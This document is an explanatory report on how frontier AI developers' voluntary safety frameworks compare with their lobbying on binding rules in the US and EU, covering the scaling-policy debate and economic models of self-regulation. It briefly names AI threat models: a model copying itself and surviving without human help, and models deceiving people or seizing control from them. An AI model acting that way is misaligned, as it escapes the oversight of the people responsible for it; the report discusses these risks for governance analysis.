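# AI developers' lobbying compared with their voluntary safety commitments

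## What the developers promised and how it differs from law

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 all five have published safety frameworks, also known as scaling policies, which describe how they will test their models for dangerous abilities and which safeguards they will add when those abilities appear. The original frameworks were voluntary. No law required them, and the companies could change or drop them. Over the same years, lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois, Washington and Brussels have worked on binding rules for the same models. A government or court can enforce such rules, and the developers have lobbied on them while their own voluntary commitments were in place.

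### How a safety framework works

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted on 19 September 2023, is the easiest policy to follow from start to finish. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, on level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous knowledge but are too unreliable to help an attacker much.

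Level 3 began at a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model would cross it if access to the model substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon, compared with the risk from search engines and textbooks alone. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could also reach level 3 by showing early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

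Anthropic promised to test its models during training every time "effective compute" grew fourfold, so that it would notice in time if one reached a dangerous level of ability. Effective compute is roughly the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better training methods. The company would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. Since a model might cross the danger level between two tests, Anthropic meant its tests to give warning early, with a safety margin equal to a sixfold growth in effective compute. This margin was wider than the gap between tests, so in principle no model would reach the real danger level unnoticed. The test for biological weapons was still unfinished. Anthropic was working out with biosecurity experts which abilities mattered and how to measure them, and it admitted to "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about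 every layer" of the problem.

If a model tripped a test, Anthropic had to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, before training it any further. The security had to be good enough that criminal or terrorist groups were unlikely to steal the weights and that even a state could do so only at significant expense. Before release, world-class experts had to attack the model with its protections switched on and fail to extract information that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expected this testing to take at least many dozens of hours for each topic.

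If the security measures were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the model. If the alarm proved false, it would write better tests, amend the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights immediately, and its chief executive and head of security would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, it could loosen the restrictions after consulting governments.

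Anthropic first used the level 3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it could not rule out the risk, so it applied the stricter standard as a precaution and reserved the right to remove it if further tests cleared the model. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had begun preparing the measures before any model needed them. The case is decent evidence that a threshold in a voluntary document can change what a company does. It does not show whether Anthropic would keep its promise to pause, because the safeguards were ready and no pause was needed.

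### The promises in order, from the White House to Seoul

Anthropic's policy built on an earlier, much looser set of promises. On 21 July 2023, President Biden hosted seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) summarised their eight promises. The companies would test models inside and outside the company, share information about risks, guard unreleased weights, and reward outsiders who found flaws. They would also mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, fund research on harms to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

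Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The list had no capability threshold, and no company promised to withhold a model that did badly in its tests. Eight more companies joined after July, according to the law firm Akin in *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*. A September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), compared models with the signing company's own best model instead of the industry's.

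Anthropic's policy introduced thresholds and pauses that same month. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which graded models from low to critical in four areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, the model's capacity to act on its own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each model received one grade before safeguards and another after them. OpenAI would release a model only if its grade after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that grade was high or lower. In the weapons category, a model was rated high if it gave anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university course in biology, real help in creating such a threat. OpenAI planned to repeat its tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled, a shorter interval than Anthropic's.

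Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) on 17 May 2024. It calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The one for biology resembles OpenAI's and applies to a model that significantly helps a non-expert develop a known biological threat. Google DeepMind would test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. If safeguards were not ready, it would put development or release on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise test. This wording is softer than Anthropic's, which also allowed a second look, but only with training already paused. Google DeepMind called its framework exploratory. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that the company aimed to have it fully working by early 2025.

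Four days later, on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments opened a summit in Seoul by announcing that 16 companies had agreed to the same set of commitments. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each would decide for itself the point at which a severe risk became intolerable and, in the extreme, would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that point. More organisations had joined by the UK government's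 update of 7 February 2025.

In Seoul, Meta and xAI promised to publish safety frameworks, as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already done on their own. Both released theirs around the time of the French summit. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, by the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, lists Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework among a flurry of similar releases. Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025, OpenAI revised its own in April 2025, and Anthropic has revised its framework repeatedly, reaching version 3.1 in April 2026.

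### What the first texts contained about regulation

The White House document is the most explicit. In its preface to *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the Biden administration called the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". According to the list of commitments, the companies themselves intended the promises to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". On paper, the seven signatories accepted that law might replace their promises. OpenAI reprinted the list in *Moving AI governance forward*, where its vice-president for global affairs, Anna Makanju, described the commitments as a contribution to the discussion of new laws.

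The company frameworks contain less about legislation. Anthropic wrote that it had designed its policy in the spirit of "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States, and said in its announcement that it hoped to offer policymakers "useful inspiration". The policy contains no request for legislation. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic stressed that it was acting unilaterally and would like every frontier developer to do the same. OpenAI did not mention legislation in its framework and promised governments only continued access to models for testing. Google DeepMind was "exploring" whether to alert outside bodies when a model reached a test threshold.

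At Seoul the companies agreed to take advice on their thresholds from their home governments, "as appropriate". In the British government's press release of 21 May 2024, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said the commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said it helped to lay the foundation for domestic regulation. None of the five original texts contains an argument that law is unnecessary, but people disagree about whether the texts made it seem so anyway.

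### What separates a promise from a binding rule

A company writes its own framework. Even the White House list of commitments, which the government negotiated, included only what the signatories would agree to. The legal commentary *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) makes this point in passing. A company can argue for or against a clause in a statute, but the legislature decides whether to include it.

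The companies also mostly did their own checking. Anthropic assigned one employee to report to its board every quarter, and mentioned external audits only in a sketch of what level 4 might require. OpenAI made the strongest written commitment, which was that independent third parties would audit its test results and safeguards. But its internal safety group, its leadership or its board would decide when, and one of its worked examples includes the condition "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". Google DeepMind promised to explore how to involve outsiders. A binding rule can give a regulator the right to demand documents, or require a third-party audit whether or not the company wants one.

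The developers can also amend their own commitments, whereas a company that dislikes a statute has to persuade lawmakers to change it. Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies, provided that the company published the change before acting on it. At OpenAI, the leadership made the decision and the board could overrule it. The Seoul signatories may alter their approaches if they publicly explain why. These procedures make it harder for a company to weaken its commitments quietly, but they don't stop it from doing so openly. There are legitimate reasons to want that freedom, since all three developers were writing tests for abilities that no model yet had.

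Voluntary commitments differ from law most sharply in what follows a breach. In November 2023, at the first AI safety summit, in Bletchley Park, four major developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given it that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

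Voluntary promises are not wholly outside the law, though. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers, and *Those AI Commitments* sets out how that power might apply to the White House list. The FTC has brought cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy schemes, and it judges a statement by the impression it leaves on an ordinary consumer. State authorities have nearly identical powers. On this reasoning, a promise to test for listed risks is specific enough to enforce, whereas a promise to "prioritize" research is much vaguer. The commentary does not present these powers as a substitute for legislation. The offence would be the misleading statement, so a developer that openly rewrote its framework before doing something risky would probably have misled nobody. A safety statute can make the missing precaution itself the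 offence. It can also provide for pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties for inadequate precautions before any damage has occurred.

### Federal preemption

In the United States, either a state or Congress can write a binding rule, and much of the lobbying since 2023 has been about which of them should. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call federal preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes express preemption, where Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject, from implied preemption, where a court infers that intention from the federal law's structure and purpose.

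States may set stricter rules than the federal one if it is a floor, but not if it is a ceiling. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law group, gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor. States may not allow more pollution than the federal standard does, but they may be stricter, and some are. Congress does not have to state a ceiling explicitly. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) explains that the Supreme Court has struck down state laws because they interfered with a ceiling that Congress meant to set.

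Suppose Congress required every frontier developer to publish a safety framework and nothing more. If that law were a floor, California could also require a third-party audit, but if it were a ceiling, no state could add to the duty to publish. Two companies could therefore both ask for "a federal standard" while disagreeing about whether states should be able to go further.

Duke University's one-page guide to preemption (2022) describes savings clauses, which preserve some state powers. Under one kind, a company that has complied with the federal statute can still be liable under state law. A sunset clause makes a provision lapse automatically. Congress can also bar states from regulating a field without setting a federal standard, in which case a developer's own framework may be the most detailed safety rule it has to follow.

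## The charge that voluntary commitments keep binding rules away, and the reply

In October 2023, about a month after Anthropic published its scaling policy, people who worked on AI risk began arguing in public about whether such policies would hold back legislation. The British government, which was about to host the Bletchley Park summit, had asked seven companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, including one it called "responsible capability scaling". People disagreed about what ministers would conclude from the companies' answers.

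ARC Evals, a non-profit team that advised companies on these policies, had worked out the general idea behind them. Its *Responsible scaling practices* (2023) called for policies that prevented dangerous situations without being "unduly burdensome". This assumes that a developer can sometimes continue safely, an assumption several of the critics rejected.

### What the critics charged

Simeon Campos, who was helping European and international bodies write AI standards, set out the charge in most detail in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, published under the name simeon_c (2023). He compared Anthropic's policy with ordinary practice in dangerous industries, where a company first states how much risk it will accept, as a likelihood and a severity, and then has to show that its activities stay below that level. The US nuclear regulator, for example, requires reactor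 designs whose cores would in theory suffer damage no more than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic's policy gave no such figures. It described a level 3 model as "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own, which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

Campos also objected to what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a careful company go ahead if it fears that reckless ones will do so first. He complained that every developer thinks of itself as the careful one. Anthropic had included only a weakened version of the clause, its exception for extreme emergencies.

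Campos based a political argument on these gaps. Companies would "push hard for the misleading version" of the policies, Campos expected, by arguing that pausing was unrealistic and would damage innovation or the country's position in an international race. Policymakers would struggle to tell a strong policy from a weak one because nobody had quantified the details that separated them. They would probably accept the weak one because it seemed to offer safety without slowing progress. Campos wanted companies to rename the documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments", to state in each one that governments should not adopt it as public policy, and to say which rules would be sufficient. Campos was predicting how companies and policymakers would behave, and the post contains no example of a company using its policy to oppose a bill.

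Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two founders of the AI company Conjecture, wanted an enforceable law or treaty to stop frontier AI development, and they said that the harm had already begun. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), they wrote that developers were using the policies "to safety-wash scaling". When they argued for a halt in meetings, people told them that they were a minority even among those who worried about AI, and that there was an acceptable way to continue. They blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for some of this. A comment on *RSPs are pauses done right* quotes the interview they were referring to, a podcast of 6 October 2023 in which Amodei explained Anthropic's policy. He expressed some sympathy for people who found the technology frightening, but called an outright pause an "extreme position" that "doesn't make much sense to me either".

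In the interview, a chief executive does present a voluntary policy as the reasonable alternative to a halt. But a halt is only one thing a law could require, and the quoted passage contains no argument against regulation in general. Leahy and Alfour describe their meetings first-hand but name nobody, so outsiders cannot check their account.

Halt advocates took the argument to the summit. PauseAI, a protest movement, held demonstrations in several countries on 21 October and called another at Bletchley Park for 1 November, according to the Campaign for AI Safety (2023), which was paying for billboards in London. A new group, Control AI, campaigned specifically against scaling policies, which it said would let companies build more powerful models "without limits or guardrails". Control AI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* credits the group with keeping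 an endorsement of scaling policies out of the summit's communiqué, and reports that the prime minister refused to use the term when asked. This is the group's account of its own success, and the communiqué might have read the same without the campaign. Still, if the account is right, the host government was more wary of the companies' preferred language than the critics had feared.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, made a milder complaint. Its head, Nate Soares, wrote in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) that "there is no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now." Soares thought it was good for companies to start naming the conditions under which they would pause, and ranked Anthropic's policy the best, though he thought all the companies' policies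 deserved an F. He objected that governments had more important things to do. They should limit computing power, monitor chips, stop the development of better chips, and appoint independent actuaries to estimate how dangerous each company was, so that nobody had to rely on the companies' own assessments.

In 2023, Akash Wasil wrote for OMFIF, a think tank on central banking and economic policy, that AI companies were not advocating the public policies that could slow the race between them, and that "some evidence" suggested they were actively opposing meaningful regulation. After the Seoul summit of May 2024, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* called scaling policies useful as one layer of defence, but unenforceable and not worth most of the safety movement's political energy.

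### What the defenders answered

The three best-known defenders of scaling policies all wanted regulation too, and each had some connection with the organisations behind the policies. Evan Hubinger was a researcher at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. Paul Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals. Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had spent months helping to get the policies adopted. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through the marriage, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

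Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) describes a sequence in which companies first promise to stop scaling when their models reach certain abilities, and to resume only when they meet certain safety targets. Governments see the system working and "use it as a basis to enact hard regulation". By the time models can seize control from people, researchers can examine a model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception, and governments require that examination. If researchers cannot yet do this, scaling stops.

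Hubinger gave several reasons to start with the companies. Governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of firms have accepted a standard and 20% ignore it, because the remedy is obvious. Early successes also give campaigners more influence in later campaigns. And because the strictest conditions apply only to future models, companies and governments accept them more easily than a sacrifice today. Calls for a pause seemed to Hubinger too vague to act on, since almost nobody said what would end one, and anyone who had an answer could have it written into a scaling policy.

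Christiano was more guarded in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), which states that voluntary policies are no substitute for regulation, because some companies will not adopt them, oversight will be weak, and the public should demand more safety than developers will volunteer. Christiano thought the policies would help legislation by giving lawmakers information about existing practice, a text to improve on, and some experience of the necessary procedures. They would also make it respectable to think that serious precautions might be needed. Christiano admitted having no special expertise in policy, and would have "significant reservations" about the voluntary policies if they turned out to make regulation harder.

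Karnofsky conceded the danger most directly, writing in *We're not ready* (2023) that governments "may refrain from regulation, or simply enshrine RSPs into regulation", instead of doing something more ambitious. But he argued that the policies do little harm in either of two political situations. If there is strong support for rules that go well beyond what companies want, lawmakers will treat the industry's standards as a minimum. If there isn't, standards that include conditional pauses are better than standards that don't.

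This argument is incomplete because it depends on political support being fixed, and the critics' complaint was that the policies would reduce that support. A legislator who might have backed a strict bill could decide that the companies were dealing with the problem. Karnofsky's remedy was for supporters to say plainly, as he did, that regulation was necessary and should be stricter than what companies impose on themselves. But only supporters who agree with him would say this, and a company's lobbyists may not agree.

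Replying beneath Campos's post, Hubinger accepted that the existing policies were insufficient and said the real disagreement was whether putting them into law would make better law easier to pass later. Hubinger thought it would, because legislators would keep returning to AI as its economic importance grew. Campos thought there would be too little time to revise a bad framework before the risks became serious. Lawmakers in several places have since returned to frontier AI repeatedly, as Hubinger expected, but that doesn't show whether the voluntary policies made the resulting bills stronger or weaker.

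Anthropic expressed a hope close to Hubinger's, writing in its *Policy Recap Q4 2023* that its policy could be "a prototype for potential regulatory approaches". A reviewer who returned to Hubinger's post in early 2025 saw no likely path to 80% of companies having reasonable policies in time, and doubted that American regulation would enforce them even if they did. The reviewer thought scaling policies backed by regulation might be "pauses done right", but voluntary ones were not. Hubinger replied that regulation had been the second step of the plan from the start.

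### The economics of forestalling a law

Economists had studied the same question in other industries. The standard account is *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), a working paper that the *Journal of Law and Economics* published in 2000. It opens with a remark by the technical director of an American appliance makers' association, who thought the only way to avoid regulation was to "move faster than the government".

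Their model has three stages. First, firms decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Second, the public sees these cuts and decides whether to campaign for a law. If it does, both sides lobby, and the result depends on how much each spends. Third, the firms produce and sell their goods under whatever rules are then in place.

People have to learn what the pollution does to them, find each other and agree on a demand before they can lobby. Because this takes effort, firms need only offer enough that fighting for more is not worth the trouble, even if that falls short of the standard the public would win in a political fight. Let U(v) be the public's well-being if it accepts a voluntary pollution cut of size v, W(v) its well-being if it lobbies for more, after subtracting what it spends on lobbying, and f the well-being it loses by getting organised. The firms look for the smallest v at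 which U(v) is at least W(v) − f.

If organising is very difficult for the public, it will never happen, and the firms do nothing. As organising gets easier, the firms have to offer more to prevent it. If it gets easy enough, these offers can become so expensive that the firms stop making them and risk a law instead. Firms are also better at preventing a law when they act together, because each would prefer to let its competitors pay for the effort.

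Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory on 17 toxic chemicals that American factories released between 1987 and 1992. No regulation limited these releases, yet the total fell by 40%. A federal law had begun to require factories to report their releases, which made it much easier for campaigners to find out who was polluting. The economists measured the threat of regulation by the number of members per head that two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, had in each state. Because environmentalists might prefer to live in clean states, they used the membership they would expect from a state's education, voting and other characteristics. States with higher expected membership had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries.

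The federal environmental agency also ran a voluntary programme for the same 17 chemicals from 1991. Releases of those chemicals fell by 42% between 1991 and 1994, compared with 22% for the other chemicals that factories had to report. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that firms took the programme as a sign that regulation might follow, though they admit that its effect is hard to measure.

These results are good evidence that firms clean up more when they expect regulation. They are much weaker evidence that cleaning up kept regulation away, because the economists explained differences in emissions and did not study which states later passed laws. States with many environmentalists may also have been cleaner for other reasons, such as bad publicity for local polluters.

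Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments to test whether companies' voluntary programmes reduce support for regulation among voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. That finding is uncomfortable for defenders of the Seoul commitments, because all five leading frontier developers signed them. However, the experiments were about the environment, and what officials say in a study may differ from how they vote on a bill.

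Two studies in Dana and Nadler's *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) seem to show the opposite. Announcements that companies were changing their practices could increase public support for legislation, although the effect depended on people's politics. The two findings may be compatible, because Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice companies had already adopted, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules that went further. If both results carry over to AI, a published framework would make it easier to pass a law requiring frameworks and harder to pass anything stricter.

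Forestalling a law need not harm the public. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, if firms prevent a campaign by acting voluntarily, the public ends up better off than if it had fought firms that had done nothing, because it gets much of the benefit without the cost of the fight. One condition is that lobbying by one side doesn't greatly change how well the other side's lobbying works. The model also assumes that the voluntary cut is binding, for instance because it is built into the firm's machinery, and that the public can see it. AI frameworks fit these assumptions badly. Developers can rewrite them, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' documents, found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them.

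Voluntary commitments can also delay binding rules. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad, models how regulators, companies and activists respond to each other over a long period. Egorov and Harstad find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. A delay of a few years matters more if Campos was right about how soon the risks would become serious.

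### A worked example

A company's interests alone cannot settle the argument, as an invented example shows. Suppose a proposed rule would cost a developer $100 million and has a 40% chance of passing. If the developer does nothing, its expected cost is $40 million. It could instead spend $15 million on a voluntary safety programme. If that persuades lawmakers that the problem is under control and cuts the chance of the rule to 10%, the expected cost is $15 million plus $10 million, or $25 million. But the programme might lead lawmakers to drop the original rule and consider a milder one, modelled on what the company already does. If the milder rule would cost $30 million and has a 50% chance of passing, the expected total is $15 million plus $15 million, or $30 million, which is still less than the expected cost of doing nothing.

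| What happens | Cost of programme | Chance of a law | Cost of the law | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voluntary programme | 0 | 40% | 100 | 40 |
| The programme makes the rule less likely | 15 | 10% | 100 | 25 |
| The programme leads to a milder law | 15 | 50% | 30 | 30 |

The developer saves money in both cases, although a law becomes less likely in one and more likely in the other. With these numbers it prefers no law by only 5, and it would prefer the milder law if that law cost less than 20. A developer that ran the programme purely out of concern for safety would behave the same way, at least until a bill appeared.

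Companies have tried the second approach elsewhere. Alcoa, the aluminium producer, had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5% from their 1990 level when it decided to testify in favour of mandatory climate legislation. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* reports that an Alcoa executive said it was important for the law to give credit for past progress. Later work by Lyon and Maxwell, summarised by the Erb Institute at the University of Michigan, describes self-regulation as "a double-edged sword" because it may prevent legislation, but if it fails to, regulators may demand more from firms that have shown they can do more.

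### Four kinds of evidence

Self-interest is consistent with both the charge and the reply, so the evidence has to come from what companies and officials did when particular bills were under consideration.

In its simplest form, the charge is that a developer cites its voluntary commitment as a reason not to pass a rule. Letters to legislators are the best place to find this argument. The chemical industry offers a precedent. Maxwell and colleagues report that Union Carbide used the industry's voluntary Responsible Care programme as a reason for refusing stricter environmental practices. The wording matters because "we already do this, so no law is needed" is a different request from "we already do this, so write the law this way."

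When a developer opposes a rule that would require what it has already promised, its opposition suggests that it values the freedom to change its mind, even if it never mentions its voluntary framework. The bill and the company's commitments have to be compared clause by clause, because a bill may combine a duty to publish a framework with new liability for damage, and a company can object to the liability while accepting the duty.

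If a minister, governor or legislator cites a voluntary commitment as a reason not to adopt a binding rule, that is better evidence for the critics than anything in a company's letter, because the critics predicted an effect on governments. Even then, the official might have opposed the rule for other reasons and used the companies' promises as an excuse.

Hubinger and Christiano predicted that voluntary commitments would become the text of laws, and by December 2025 this had begun to happen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes these frameworks as increasingly important because legislation now uses them. But the assessment implies a median score of only 18%, and estimates that a company adopting every leading practice among its peers would reach 54%. A law that makes such frameworks the minimum leaves room for improvement, but if it makes them the maximum, it fixes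 their weaknesses in place, which is close to what Campos feared.

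## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before Anthropic published its scaling policy. The draft set stricter rules for AI systems that could do more harm. Systems for sensitive uses such as hiring and education counted as "high-risk", and their providers would have to meet requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. Classifying systems by use suits single-purpose software, but a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 can write a poem or rank job applicants. Lawmakers had to decide whether the duties should fall on the company that builds such a model or on the one that uses it for a high-risk purpose. Google and Microsoft lobbied to keep the duties off the builder, and OpenAI made a similar case.

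### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's requests are public because TIME obtained the Commission's records under freedom of information rules. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. The employees worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. A Commission source told TIME that they described OpenAI's efforts to reduce risks but did not explicitly argue that these efforts entitled it to lighter regulation.

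Three months later OpenAI came closer to that argument in a seven-page white paper for EU officials. It described its safeguards, including a ban on generating images of specific individuals and work on tools to detect AI-made images. It called its approach "industry-leading" but complained that, "despite measures such as those previously outlined", the draft might classify all its general-purpose systems as high-risk. Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, read this as "trust us to self-regulate" and added that OpenAI refused whenever anyone proposed making its safety work a legal minimum.

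The white paper supports only part of Leufer's complaint. OpenAI wanted lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classified a generative system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for authentic human work. It proposed relying instead on another part of the Act, which required providers to label AI-generated content and tell users that they were dealing with an AI. OpenAI already listed telling users among its safeguards, so on this point it accepted a legal duty that matched its own practice while resisting one that went further. It also asked to be allowed to make safety updates quickly, without a long official assessment first, and requested exemptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions.

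OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The version the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 left out the amendment and included a new exemption for systems that only assist human decisions. The Parliament also set a separate, shorter list of duties for foundation models, its term for powerful models trained on large amounts of data. These duties included risk assessments and disclosure about copyrighted training material. OpenAI told TIME that it supported the separate category and had written its comments at policymakers' request. Google and Microsoft had also pressed for lighter duties, so it is impossible to tell from the documents how much of the change was due to OpenAI.

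On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. Eight days later, in London, he took the dispute over the Act public, saying of its high-risk provisions: "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating." *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that he cited "technical limits to what's possible". By that Friday he had withdrawn the threat, and DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* quotes his tweet that the company had "no plans to leave". Altman was pressing for a weaker law, and had told Reuters that the draft was "going to get pulled back", but these remarks did not offer OpenAI's voluntary measures as a substitute.

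### "Mandatory self-regulation"

On 18 November 2023, during the last negotiations between the Parliament and the member states, France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal position paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. The paper opposes "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposes "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. The three governments argued that the risks lay in how people used AI systems, not in the technology itself.

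Under their plan, the developer of every foundation model would have to publish a model card, a fact sheet on what the model can do and where it fails. The card might give the number of parameters, the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find weaknesses. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report a developer that broke the code. There would be no penalties at first. If developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches during an observation period, the EU could create penalties after studying the failures and the likely effects of punishing them.

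The plan's only compulsory element was publishing the card. It contained no capability threshold and no duty to hold back a dangerous model, so it required less of developers than Anthropic had promised two months earlier. It suggested building on principles the G7 countries had agreed in the Hiroshima process and on developers' existing practice, but did not mention any company's safety framework.

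The French and German positions followed months of lobbying by two young companies, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, traced their contacts. Mistral had only 22 employees, but its chief lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs. In 2022, while still in government, O said "we need more regulation." The following year he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including with Chancellor Olaf Scholz.

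In lobbying papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl, Aleph Alpha argued that the EU should regulate uses of AI models but not the models themselves. The governments later adopted this argument and added the offer of a code in exchange for no rules on models. Neither Aleph Alpha nor Mistral had a published framework to put forward. Mistral first promised to write one six months later, in Seoul, and Aleph Alpha was not among the original signatories there.

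The episode therefore supports critics of self-regulation on one important point, since ministers from the EU's three largest economies did propose codes of conduct as a reason to keep binding rules out of a statute. But it is poor evidence against scaling policies, because the companies that gained most from the proposal had not adopted one. American developers may have benefited as well. Corporate Europe Observatory cites the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who reported that people involved in the negotiations saw lobbying by Microsoft and Google fade towards the end because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". When Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral in February 2024, Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to find out whether Mistral had been a front, though the timing alone doesn't prove that it was.

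The proposal failed because the Act needed the Parliament's agreement and the Parliament would not accept the proposal. When the three governments first pressed for a change of approach, the Parliament's officials walked out of a meeting, according to Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023). One official told Euractiv (2023) that the paper was "a declaration of war". Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, had already considered leaving foundation models out of the text and letting officials deal with them later. He concluded that "delegating is not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

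The negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. It put binding duties on the models themselves and divided them into two tiers, which the three governments had explicitly opposed. But the lobbying still had an effect. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the deal dropped most of the obligations the Parliament had wanted, such as checks on fundamental rights, and imposed only transparency rules on models below a threshold of computing power. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable for us".

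### How the code of practice works

The final Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and to have a policy for obeying copyright law. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

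The Act's requirements cover roughly the same subjects as a safety framework, but its instruction to assess and reduce risks doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, adds detail. Developers who follow its safety and security chapter write a framework, set the levels of risk at which they will act, and decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it. They then report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

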